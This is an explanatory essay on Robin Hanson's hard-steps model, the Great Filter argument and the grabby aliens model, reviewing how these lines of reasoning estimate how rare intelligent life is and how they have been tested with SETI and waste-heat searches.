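# Hard steps, the Great Filter and grabby aliens: Robin Hanson's arguments about how hard intelligence is to produce

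## The hard-steps model, from Carter in 1983 to Hanson in 1998

Earth is the only planet known to have intelligent life. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has tried since the 1990s to work out how much that single case can reveal about how hard intelligence is to produce. He derived the idea of a Great Filter from the lack of any visible sign of civilisations elsewhere. The filter is the whole set of obstacles between dead matter and a lasting civilisation that spreads visibly through space. He also uses the dates of the main events in the history of life in a separate argument, the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter put forward in 1983 and Hanson extended in the 1990s.

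The mere fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not seem to help us judge how hard it is to produce. Suppose intelligence arises on one in ten planets like Earth, or on one in a trillion. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did arise. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. *How hard is artificial intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that some writers on artificial intelligence ignore this effect when they argue that intelligence cannot be very hard to produce, and that clever engineers should manage it, because blind evolution did.

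Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrated the point with a barn that is losing wheat. The owner suspects mice and rats equally, sets a mousetrap too small to hold a rat, and catches a mouse. The catch is not evidence against rats, because unless mice were very rare, the trap would have caught one under either theory. People who find intelligent life on their own planet are in the same position.

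### Carter's coincidence

Carter thought the timing of our arrival was more informative than the fact of it. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation. The Sun can burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, which in 1983 was the usual estimate of how long Earth could stay fit for life. Carter could see no connection between these two times, since the slowness of evolution depends on the complexity of living things and the slowness with which a star burns depends on the weakness of gravity. Yet the Sun is only about halfway through its life, so the two times agree to within a factor of about two.

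To explain the match, Carter asked how long evolution would take on average to produce intelligence if the star lasted forever. If that average were far shorter than the Sun's life, humans should have appeared early, but they did not. An average about as long as the Sun's life would be a coincidence, which Carter was willing to consider only if the evidence ruled out everything else. That leaves an average far longer than the Sun's life. Nearly all planets would then run out of time, and observers would exist only on the few where evolution went unusually fast. Even those observers should expect evolution to have taken a good part of their star's life, because planets where it went faster still are even rarer. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare, even if planets like ours are common.

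Carl Shulman, in slides hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks the audience to imagine that intelligence had appeared in the first 1% of Earth's habitable period. This would be likely if intelligence were very easy to evolve and very unlikely if it were hard. A late arrival is therefore evidence that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, but it doesn't show whether it is hard or absurdly hard. The argument depends on this asymmetry, and much of the later work has a similar limit.

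### Kinds of step

Carter supposed that the evolution of intelligence needed several steps, each with its own chance of happening per unit of time. Eyes seem to have a short waiting time, since even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. Wings evolved in only a few lineages, so they presumably take longer, and no living thing has evolved a freely turning wheel. Carter used wings and wheels only to show how widely the rates vary, as neither is necessary for a civilisation. Steps with short waiting times are almost certain to happen, so they can be left out of the calculation. The result depends on the number of required steps that are slow compared with the habitable window, the time during which the planet can support life.

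A hard step is a required event with a constant small chance per unit time and an expected waiting time longer than the time available, while an easy step is a required event whose expected waiting time is short compared with the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter compared the distinction to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws and hard in a dozen. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call hard steps "try-try" steps, because failure today leaves the chances for tomorrow unchanged. They also add delay steps, which take a roughly fixed time, such as the slow build-up of oxygen in the air, and try-once steps, which succeed or fail only once, such as a planet forming at the right distance from its star.

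### The mathematics

If a step has a constant chance per unit time and an average waiting time a, the probability that it happens within a time t is 1 − e^(−t/a). When a is much larger than T, the length of the habitable window, this probability is very nearly t/a for any t up to T. The step is then about equally likely to happen at any time in the window, and its difficulty affects only how likely it is to happen at all.

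Now take n hard steps that must happen in a fixed order, with average waiting times a₁, a₂, and so on up to aₙ. The probability density for any particular set of durations is close to 1/(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ), whatever the durations are, as long as they fit into the window together. For two steps, the pairs of durations that fit fill a triangle with area T²/2. For n steps they fill a region with volume T^n/n!, where n! stands for 1 × 2 × … × n. Multiplying the density by the volume gives the chance that a planet completes all the steps:

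P ≈ T^n / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

With n hard steps, the chance thus grows as the nth power of the time available, so the number of steps matters a lot when comparing planets.

The timing result follows from the same picture. Among the planets that succeed, every set of durations that fits in the window is about equally likely, whatever the waiting times a₁ to aₙ. The dates of the steps are therefore distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and since nothing favours one piece over another, each has an average length of T/(n + 1). One of these pieces is the time between the last step and the end of the window.

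For example, suppose the window is 5 billion years (5 Gyr) and there are two hard steps, with average waiting times of 50 and 500 Gyr. The chance of success is 25/(2 × 50 × 500), or about 0.0005. Doubling the window to 10 Gyr quadruples that chance. On planets that succeed within 5 Gyr, each step takes 1.67 Gyr on average, and the average time left at the end is also 1.67 Gyr. An observer on one of these planets could not tell from the dates that one step was ten times harder than the other.

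In *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay first circulated in 1996, Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks have one to five dials, in order, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes on average ten times as long to open as the one before it. Hanson then considers only the rare cases in which all five locks open within the hour.

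| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about as long as usual. The four-dial and five-dial locks each take as long as the time left over at the end, even though the five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial one.

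The model can also include other kinds of step. Easy steps and delay steps use up part of the window, so if they take a total time E, each remaining piece averages (T − E)/(n + 1). A try-once step multiplies the chance of success by a constant and does not change the timing. Hanson and colleagues also note that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A cell turns cancerous only after several mutations, each of which would take much longer than a lifetime, on average, to appear in any one cell. But a human body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. Researchers can observe these successes and failures directly, which nobody can yet do for planets, and they have confirmed the power law in the timing.

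A more natural objection is that there may be many routes to intelligence, and a step that looks required may only be part of the route our ancestors took. The statistician David Aldous examined this objection in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012). He calls the underlying theory highly speculative but concludes that the objection has no force. Hanson explains in *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Aldous extended the equal-spacing result to any tree of possible paths, where several processes could occur at each fork and the first to occur determines which path is taken.

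### Must early life be easy?

Under the hard-steps model, life could have appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable even if its origin was a hard step. Many people have instead inferred from this early start that life must start easily. In a draft excerpt from *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) asked why a step with an expected time of trillions of years would happen on Earth within a few hundred million years of becoming possible. He answered that on a planet with observers it has to, because all the steps must fit into the habitable window, and the more hard steps there are, the less time each one can have taken.

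Hanson worked this out in his 1998 paper *Must Early Life Be Easy? The Rhythm of Major Evolutionary Transitions*. In 1999, a member of an internet mailing list argued that life either came from space or started easily, because Earth's crust became stable about 4 billion years ago and life seems to have appeared 3.86 billion years ago. Hanson's reply, *Re: Our rocky solar system may be rare* (1999), only pointed to the 1998 paper.

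Life's early start is weaker evidence that life starts easily if many other hard steps came after it. Suppose that the window is 5.5 Gyr and that there were seven hard steps, the first of which was the origin of life. The chance that life would start within the first 0.4 Gyr is then 1 − (1 − 0.4/5.5)⁷, or about 41%. If life starts easily, the chance is close to 100%, so an early start favours an easy origin by a factor of about two and a half, which is only weak evidence. If the origin of life were the only hard step, the chance would be just 7%, and an early start would be much stronger evidence for an easy origin.

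The time left after the last step provides another test of the model. The chance that at least L years remain is the chance that all n random points fall into the first T − L years, which is (1 − L/T)^n. For seven steps, a window of 5.5 Gyr and 1.1 Gyr remaining, this is 0.8⁷, or 21%. So the 1.1 Gyr that many researchers expect is longer than the seven-step average of 0.69 Gyr, but unremarkable. With 14 steps, the chance would drop below 5%. The test is also weak evidence against a small number of steps, since with only one hard step there would still be a 20% chance that 1.1 Gyr or less remained.

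### Counting the steps

The same relation can be used to estimate the number of hard steps, n, from the time left. If each piece of the window averages T/(n + 1) and the last piece has length L, the natural estimate of n is T/L − 1, which is the time already passed divided by the time remaining.

In 1983 Carter believed that about as much time remained before the death of the Sun as had already passed, so he concluded that there could have been only one or two hard steps. He had expected many more, because the fossil record seemed to show a long series of advances on the way to humans. He considered two explanations for the discrepancy. One was that some unforeseen overheating or cooling would make Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun died. The other, which he preferred, was that most of the advances were unnecessary, since nothing obvious prevents egg-laying animals from founding a civilisation.

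Later climate research supported the shorter window. The Sun brightens as it ages, and the extra heat speeds up the weathering of rocks, which removes the carbon dioxide that plants need. Complex life may therefore have only about 1 Gyr left. By 2007 Carter had cut the window to about 6 Gyr, five-sixths of which had passed, and raised his estimate to between four and eight hard steps. His best fit was five, or six if life began on Mars and travelled to Earth. In 2008 Andrew Watson, an environmental scientist at the University of East Anglia, estimated four. Centauri Dreams' *life as rarity in the cosmos* (2008) gives examples of Watson's steps, such as the change from unlinked replicating molecules to chromosomes.

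Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from two different pieces of the window. They put the whole window at 5.4 Gyr and the time remaining at 1.1 Gyr, which gives 3.9 steps. They put the time between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing at 0.4 Gyr, which gives 12.5 steps, or between 5.7 and 26 given the uncertainty about when life began. They settle on a middle value of at least six. The two estimates can differ this much because each rests on the length of one random piece, and such lengths vary a lot. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a piece is about 85% of its average length.

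The estimates are also sensitive to the dates. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used 1.5 Gyr for the time remaining, which would lower the figure of 3.9 to about 2.9. If 1.9 Gyr remain, it falls to about 2.3. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) describes the work of the astronomer David Kipping, who puts the time remaining at about 0.9 Gyr, which raises the figure to nearly five. Any estimate from life's early start also depends heavily on the date used for that start. The oldest undisputed microfossils are 3.465 billion years old, but carbon in zircon crystals may be a trace of life from 4.1 billion years ago.

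A third approach is to look for evenly spaced events in the fossil record. Carter did this with a list from the palaeontologist J. William Schopf: photosynthesising bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, cells with nuclei perhaps 2.5 billion years ago, sex about 1.2 billion years ago and large animals about 0.6 billion years ago. With the origin of life at the start and humans at the end, this makes six steps, spaced on average about 0.8 billion years apart. Hanson reviews similar evidence and counts seven to nine steps, about 0.3 billion years apart, with at most one of them in the last hundred million years. I would not put much weight on the difference, because both lists depend on judgements about which events were necessary and which merely left good fossils.

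The late rise of oxygen may lower the estimated number of hard steps. Large animals need air rich in oxygen, which Earth did not have until about the last billion years. If the oxygen simply took that long to build up, the wait was a delay step, the real window for later steps was much shorter, and the estimate drops back to Carter's original one or two. Carter replied that life itself produced the oxygen. Photosynthesis released it, and more advanced organisms buried more carbon when they died, which kept the oxygen from recombining with that carbon. On this account, the rise of oxygen was a consequence of hard steps and does not shorten the window. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Earth's history contained no hard steps at all.

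### When catastrophes undo steps

All these counts assume that a completed step is never undone. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) drops that assumption. One version of its model has six hard steps, each with an average waiting time a thousand times Earth's habitable lifetime. Catastrophes strike at a constant rate, and until life completes the third step, any catastrophe sends it back to the beginning.

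When catastrophes are frequent, about a hundred per habitable lifetime, the vulnerable steps on successful planets happen almost at once. Life has to get through its fragile stage between two disasters, so the time these steps take depends on the length of that gap and hardly at all on the length of the habitable window. The other steps spread out evenly over the remaining time. An observer who counted evenly spaced events would find about four hard steps when there were six.

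Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect, since a lineage must take the required step before it reaches the dead end. And if complex life is more fragile than simple life, the steps come closer together towards the present. This weakens a standard use of the model, ruling out a hard step whenever several changes happen close together. The early origin of life could include more than one hard step, and so could the last 500 million years, where even spacing would allow only one or two. The counts in the previous section may therefore be too low.

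### How hard were the steps?

The number of hard steps does not determine how unlikely intelligence is, because the dates of steps that all happened in time hardly depend on their expected waiting times. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate those waiting times in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They chose the transitions in advance from the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence, and used the date of each to estimate its rate.

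Their Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible waiting times, and updates it on the dates of the transitions. The prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude between roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the likelihood of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would finish within Earth's habitable lifetime. Without this correction, the calculation makes it almost certain that every transition would happen within 100 billion years. The corrected calculation still makes very short waiting times implausible, but not very long ones, because the likelihood levels off at a constant above zero as waiting times grow.

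For three transitions (life, cells with nuclei, and intelligence), the prior gave a 27% probability that the chance of reaching intelligence in the time available was better than 1%. Updating on the dates lowered that probability to 0.2%. It also lowered the probability that the chance was better than one in 10¹² from 51% to about 6%. The dates are therefore substantial evidence against the view that intelligence evolves easily.

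The dates do much less to show how rare intelligence is. They fit a waiting time of a trillion years as well as one of a billion billion, so the probability assigned to extreme values comes from the prior, whose upper limit is a matter of choice. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how far they would have to lower that limit to change the result. With three transitions, they would have to cap waiting times at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is better than one in ten. They consider such a limit unrealistically strict, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

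A second, independent origin of life, or signs of life within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable, would rule out extremely long waiting times for life to begin. Similarly, the more than 40 separate origins of multicellular life show that multicellularity is no great obstacle. A late rise of oxygen has a smaller effect. When the model allowed land vertebrates to evolve only after oxygen had reached modern levels, and intelligence only after land vertebrates, faster rates became more plausible, but over 60% of the weight stayed on chances below one in 10¹².

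The result depends most heavily on the philosophical assumption that our existence is no evidence about how common intelligence is. Some philosophers instead accept the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied SIA to their model, it ruled out extremely slow rates and made intelligence likely. They decline to adopt SIA because it also favours almost any theory that posits enough observers, however bizarre.

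## The Great Filter argument of 1996 and its critics

The dates of past steps are weak evidence of how unlikely intelligence is. The lack of visible civilisations elsewhere is more direct evidence, because it limits how often a star can give rise to a civilisation that spreads. Hanson argued this in *The Great Filter*, the 1996 essay that contains the example of the five locks.

### From an empty sky to a filter

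Hanson starts from the observation that life on Earth has spread into nearly every niche it could reach, and that humans have done the same. When Imperial China turned away from exploration for a time, rival peoples in Europe explored instead. A few individuals are enough to fill a niche, even if everyone else is uninterested, and those who succeed leave more descendants. Hanson therefore expects that if space travel becomes practical, some of our descendants will settle the planets, then other stars and eventually other galaxies.

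Hanson thought that a rich enough society could already almost build slow, self-sufficient starships, and that tiny self-reproducing machines might make the journey within a few centuries. He gave our descendants more than a one in a thousand chance of starting a rapid expansion within the next million years. Once the expansion covered more space than any single disaster could destroy, only another expansion of similar power should be able to stop it.

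Expansion on this scale should also be visible. Settlers would rearrange matter to suit themselves, for example by turning asteroids into solar collectors that block much of a star's light. Yet nobody has dismantled Jupiter or the asteroid belt, and simple physical processes account well for the appearance of nearby stars and other galaxies. Hanson concluded that no star in the part of the universe we can see has ever produced such an expansion. The path from dead matter to lasting expansion must therefore be extremely improbable. He divided it into nine stages, without claiming that the list was complete:

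1. The right star system, including organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where humanity is now
9. Expansion through space

Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through the early stages, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how we might get through the last one. If all these accounts were right, the universe would be full of visible civilisations. We see none, so at least one account must be wrong. If there are also other routes to expansion, very different from ours, and nobody has completed those either, then our own route must be even harder than if it were the only one.

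### The size of the filter

To estimate the size of the filter, Hanson let F(t) stand for the chance, per unit volume of space, that an expansion has begun by time t after the Big Bang. We see a region r light-years away as it was r years ago. If expansions travel at close to the speed of light, the number that should have reached us is therefore at least

∫₀ᵀ 4πr² F(T − r) dr

where T is the age of the universe minus a million years, which allows time for settlers to make visible changes. Since none has arrived, this number cannot be much more than one. If expansions start at a constant rate, the chance that any given star has produced one is at most about 1 in 10²², because the visible universe has about 10²² stars.

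Eleven steps with a 1% chance each would be enough to explain a filter of this size, since 100¹¹ is 10²². In Hanson's version, nine of the eleven are biological hard steps with an average expected time of 30 billion years. The other two are try-once steps: one star in a hundred is suitable, and a civilisation at our stage has a 1% chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation.

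The figure of 30 Gyr is approximate. Hanson spaced the biological steps about 0.3 Gyr apart, so each had roughly a 1% chance of happening in the time it took. But nine steps with that spacing imply a window of about 3 Gyr, and the hard-steps formula then gives a chance of (3/30)⁹/9!, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, whereas Hanson needs 10⁻¹⁸. Raising the average expected time to about 70 Gyr would close the gap, and that change makes little difference to an argument about 22 orders of magnitude.

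The probabilities of the steps multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to the total. We can infer only this total from the silence, and it would be the same if one step supplied all 22 orders of magnitude and the rest were easy. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, which he considered the least understood part of the path. He added that many biologists already expected intelligence to be rare, since tool use on the human scale has evolved only once.

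Even if most of the filter lies in the past, humanity's odds could still be poor. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) used a count of more than 10²⁰ stars and supposed that a tenth of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, still lies ahead. That tenth is a factor of more than 100, so our chance of ever expanding would be below 1%.

### Why finding life would be bad news

If the total stays the same, every past step that turns out to be easy leaves more of the filter for the other steps. Suppose we thought the origin of life accounted for eight of the 22 orders of magnitude, and then learned that life starts easily. Other steps would have to account for those eight, and if two of those orders of magnitude fell in our future, our chance of expanding would drop by a factor of 100. Optimism about our future therefore conflicts with the belief that the past steps were easy.

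In August 1996, a month before the date on the first version of Hanson's argument, David McKay and colleagues reported possible traces of ancient life in a Martian meteorite, ALH84001. If life had begun independently on Mars, the steps from dead matter to simple cells would have to be fairly easy, unless Mars and Earth shared some unusual environment. If life had instead travelled from one planet to the other, the discovery would be little evidence of how easily life starts. Most researchers now think that non-biological processes can explain the features in the meteorite, so it is not good evidence that life starts easily.

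The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hoped that probes would find Mars sterile and thought that more complex fossils there would be worse news. Fossils of bacteria would rule out only the earliest steps as the main filter, while fossils of something like a vertebrate would rule out most of the candidates in our past.

Bostrom looked for past steps that happened only once and took a long time after their prerequisites were in place. The second criterion is weak, because a long delay can suggest that a step was hard but not how hard. He also argued that a future filter would have to stop virtually every civilisation. Asteroid strikes would miss some, and a collapse lasting a thousand years would only delay expansion. A better candidate is a dangerous technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and almost none survives.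 Some writers propose artificial intelligence as that technology.

A 2021 Vox article argued that UFOs, in the unlikely event that they were alien probes, would be good news, because a civilisation more advanced than ours would have survived our stage. Hanson disagreed in *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that an advanced civilisation that had not become huge and visible would show that much of the filter lies beyond its level, and therefore beyond ours. It might also have come here to stop us from expanding. In Hanson's view, the only encouraging discovery would be a huge, visible civilisation, because that would imply that the filter as a whole is smaller.

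A failed search for alien life can be good or bad news, depending on the search. In 1996 Hanson welcomed failures to detect radio signals from civilisations like ours, because they suggest that more of the filter is behind us. In the 2021 post he called it bad news to look further into space and still find it dead, because that suggests a larger total filter. He also endorsed the self-indication assumption (SIA) there. More civilisations reach our stage if the early steps are easy, so SIA favours a larger future filter. This counts against his 1996 view that most of the filter is biological.

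### Would civilisations expand?

Perhaps no civilisation can travel between the stars. Hanson accepted that interstellar space might be harsher than it looks, and noted that a lower maximum travel speed would leave a smaller filter to explain. A future filter need not then mean extinction, because our descendants might survive for a very long time without ever leaving the Solar System in large numbers.

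The known obstacles do not seem large enough to rule out interstellar travel. Bostrom calculated that self-replicating probes moving at 1% of the speed of light could colonise the galaxy in about twenty million years, a short time compared with the billions of years that evolution took on Earth. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculated that a 10-kilogram probe at that speed would have 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit would receive in about nine hours. The harder problem is building machines that can repair and copy themselves after the journey, which nobody has done.

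Civilisations might also choose not to expand. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a civilisation must give up territorial ambition and aggression to survive its own nuclear weapons. Hanson replied that nearly all civilisations would have to make this choice, and that Sagan and Newman gave no reason to expect this. If only one civilisation in a million expanded, restraint would explain six of the 22 orders of magnitude and leave 16 unexplained. Restraint would also have to last, although any group that abandoned it would gain resources and descendants. Hanson thought that stopping such groups would take something like a strong world government that controlled reproduction and even the spread of ideas.

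According to the related zoo hypothesis, advanced civilisations leave our surroundings alone as a nature preserve. But our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so the preserve would have to include nearly everything we can see. Its keepers would also have to stop anyone from broadcasting into it, which would be hard because, by an estimate Hanson cites, the energy of a single star could power an intermittent signal detectable across the universe.

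### How much of the sky is silent?

Another objection is that astronomers have barely looked for alien signals. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, described possible radio signals along eight dimensions, including frequency, bandwidth and position in space, and calculated how much of that range several large searches had covered. The fraction was about the same as the volume of a large hot tub divided by that of Earth's oceans. One major search could not have ruled out a network of continuous one-megawatt transmitters spaced about a light-year apart.

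Spahn and Teufl (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*. In their model, planets gain and lose life at random, and contact requires a civilisation's signals to arrive during the 65 years in which humans could have noticed them. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability of contact so far was below 0.42. It fell below 0.06 when planets typically needed about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation capable of interstellar communication.

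These results are good reasons not to treat the lack of radio contact as strong evidence. They weaken Hanson's argument less, because it depends on our not seeing large changes to stars and planets. Wright and colleagues also question the inference from the absence of aliens on Earth, because it assumes that any visitors would have settled here permanently. Humans can cross Earth in days, yet most places on it still show no obvious sign of them. Nor has anyone searched the Solar System thoroughly for small alien machines.

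Searches for waste heat test Hanson's premise more directly. A civilisation that captures starlight must eventually release the energy, mostly as infrared radiation. A swarm of collectors around a star, known as a Dyson sphere, would dim the star's visible light and add infrared. One search of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, so it ruled out only the most extreme cases.

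Later work has lowered the threshold. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated how much waste heat could be hidden in the infrared light of 19,617 nearby galaxies. They concluded with 95% confidence that at most 0.016% of such galaxies convert 21% or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at about room temperature. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, object that this sample excludes galaxies whose colours suggest active black holes or bursts of star formation, and that a real case might be among them. Huang and colleagues had found that including those galaxies hardly changed their limit.

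Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 galaxies individually and found no sign of Dyson spheres. To check the method, they added artificial signals to the data and found they could detect swarms that captured 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that had stopped forming stars. In star-forming spirals, where warm dust looks similar, a swarm had to capture about 20% to be detectable. In a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, even the lower threshold is about 28 orders of magnitude more than humanity captures in space today.

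In our own galaxy, an earlier search of about five million stars had found a few with unexplained infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of these stars with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the unexplained infrared light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star.

These searches support a smaller filter than Hanson's. At Bostrom's figure of 100 billion stars per galaxy, 20,000 galaxies contain about 2 × 10¹⁵ stars, seven orders of magnitude fewer than 10²². Counting the rest requires assuming that expansions would have reached us from much more distant galaxies, or would be obvious without a dedicated search.

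Ivliev argues that expansion may be hard to see. A cautious civilisation could preserve its knowledge and observe other planets with small probes that use little energy and limit how often they copy themselves, and no waste-heat survey would detect it. But Ivliev considers it implausible that every advanced civilisation would refuse to send probes, because they take few resources and insure against the loss of everything on one planet. A single old civilisation could spread them through its part of the galaxy in about ten million years, so the lack of any known artefact in the Solar System still counts as evidence against such a civilisation in our part.

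This version of the argument rests on weaker evidence than Hanson's because few people have looked for artefacts. Also, if slow probes could have reached us only from within our own galaxy, their absence is evidence about at most about 10¹¹ stars, and the filter shrinks from 22 orders of magnitude to about 11. Hanson would answer that expansion is unlikely to stay quiet, since groups that use more of the available resources should outgrow those that leave them unused.

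### Does uncertainty remove the paradox?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the number of civilisations we expect to exist and the absence of any sign of them. The expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor when the true values are extremely uncertain.

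They illustrate the problem with nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. Their product gives each star a one in a billion chance of hosting a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100. The probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%. A few very small factors are enough to make an empty galaxy likely, and the high average comes from the cases in which most of the factors are large.

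Sandberg and colleagues then replaced the toy numbers with ranges based on current scientific knowledge. Before taking the silence into account, they found a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raised these to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the universe, depending on how much they assumed the silence rules out.

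Seeing no sign of aliens most changes our estimates of the factors we are least sure about, and in this model the origin of life is the most uncertain. The filter is therefore probably in the past, and the empty sky is only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Strong evidence that life starts easily would remove much of the uncertainty about its origin and make a later filter more likely, as Hanson and Bostrom feared.

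Hanson agrees with Sandberg's group that the whole path may be extremely improbable, but they disagree about whether the silence should surprise us. Hanson held that at least one standard account must be wrong, while Sandberg and colleagues think that scientists' current knowledge is uncertain enough to leave a substantial chance of an empty universe. Their numbers depend on how much probability they give to an extremely rare origin of life, for which there is little direct evidence. Anyone confident that chemistry readily produces life, and that evolution then readily produces intelligence, would still have to explain the silence.

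## The grabby aliens model of 2021 and the later dispute over hard steps

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues combined the hard-steps model, which concerns the time available on one planet, with the Great Filter argument, which concerns the lack of visible alien civilisations. They started from the puzzle that, if civilisations everywhere have to get through several hard steps, humans have arrived surprisingly early in the history of the universe.

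### Why humans look early

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest of them, the red dwarfs, can last about two thousand times longer. Under the power law for hard steps, if there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation, as long as the chance remains small. If planets around red dwarfs are habitable, most civilisations should arise there, mostly in the very distant future.

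To measure how early we are, Hanson and colleagues calculated the rate at which civilisations should appear at each time t after the Big Bang:

rate(t) ∝ ∫ (t − b)^(n−1) × ρ(b) × S(t − b) db

Here b is the date a star forms, ρ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form, and S(t − b) is the share of planets that stay habitable for at least t − b. The first factor comes from the power law for n hard steps. The result depends heavily on n and on the longest time a planet can stay habitable.

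Hanson and his co-authors say in their summary that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 Gyr. In their detailed results, however, up to a tenth of all civilisations could have appeared by now if there are six hard steps and a limit of 10 Gyr, and being in the first tenth is only mildly surprising. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are in the first 1% on almost any assumptions.

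The usual answer is that red dwarfs cannot support advanced life. Their planets tend to keep one side always facing the star, and flares may strip away the air. Hanson and colleagues found that strongly favouring heavier stars is not enough to solve the puzzle, and that small stars must be excluded almost entirely. They consider this too strict, because it assumes that advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Planets covered by oceans, for example, would avoid most of these problems.

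### A deadline

Hanson and colleagues instead question the assumption that one civilisation has no effect on whether others appear later. If some civilisations spread until they fill the universe, no others can begin in unoccupied space after that. Most of the civilisations that would otherwise have appeared later will then never exist, and the date of humanity's appearance is typical of civilisations that begin in unoccupied space.

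They use "grabby" for civilisations that spread. In their model, each one expands in all directions at the same constant speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and keeps that space until it meets another. The chance that a grabby civilisation has begun in a given region by time t grows as t^n, but new ones can begin only in space that none holds yet.

Each simulation scatters up to 100 million possible starting points across space and picks their dates from the power law. It then works through them from the earliest and deletes every point that an earlier civilisation would already have reached. The remaining points represent the grabby civilisations. Changing the expansion speed or the overall birth rate only stretches or shrinks the resulting pattern, so the simulations need to vary only n.

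### Fitting the three numbers

Hanson and colleagues estimate the power n from counts of hard steps in Earth's history, using 6 as a middle value and treating 3 to 12 as plausible. The range is wide partly because n applies to galaxy-sized regions, where the power is usually higher than for one planet. Long delay steps on Earth would lower n, while hard steps before Earth formed, or still ahead of us, would raise it.

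The model includes the number of hard steps, n, but not what each step is. A hard step in the chemistry of the first cells adds one to n, and so does a hard step in the evolution of brains. Even a perfect estimate of n would therefore not show how many of the steps concern intelligence.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilisations from our own date. They assume that humans have some chance of starting a grabby civilisation within about ten million years, and that today is a typical date for such a start. They let each simulated civilisation in turn stand for us and set its starting date to 13.8 Gyr, which converts simulated time into years. The estimate doesn't depend on whether our descendants ever expand, just as someone on a strange planet who could tell that they were able to jump 1.3 metres instead of 0.5 would learn about its gravity without jumping. Because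 our date is used to fit the model, it cannot also be used to test it.

The expansion speed is estimated from our seeing no regions under alien control. Suppose a civilisation began a time b ago and has expanded at speed s since, and let c be the speed of light. We can see it if it began within a distance c × b, but it has already reached us if it began within s × b. The smaller sphere has (s/c)³ of the larger one's volume, so the fraction of visible starting points from which the civilisation has not yet arrived is 1 − (s/c)³. This is 99.9% at a tenth of the speed of light, 87.5% at half and only 27% at nine-tenths. Near the speed of light, a civilisation arrives soon after its light does, leaving little time to see it coming.

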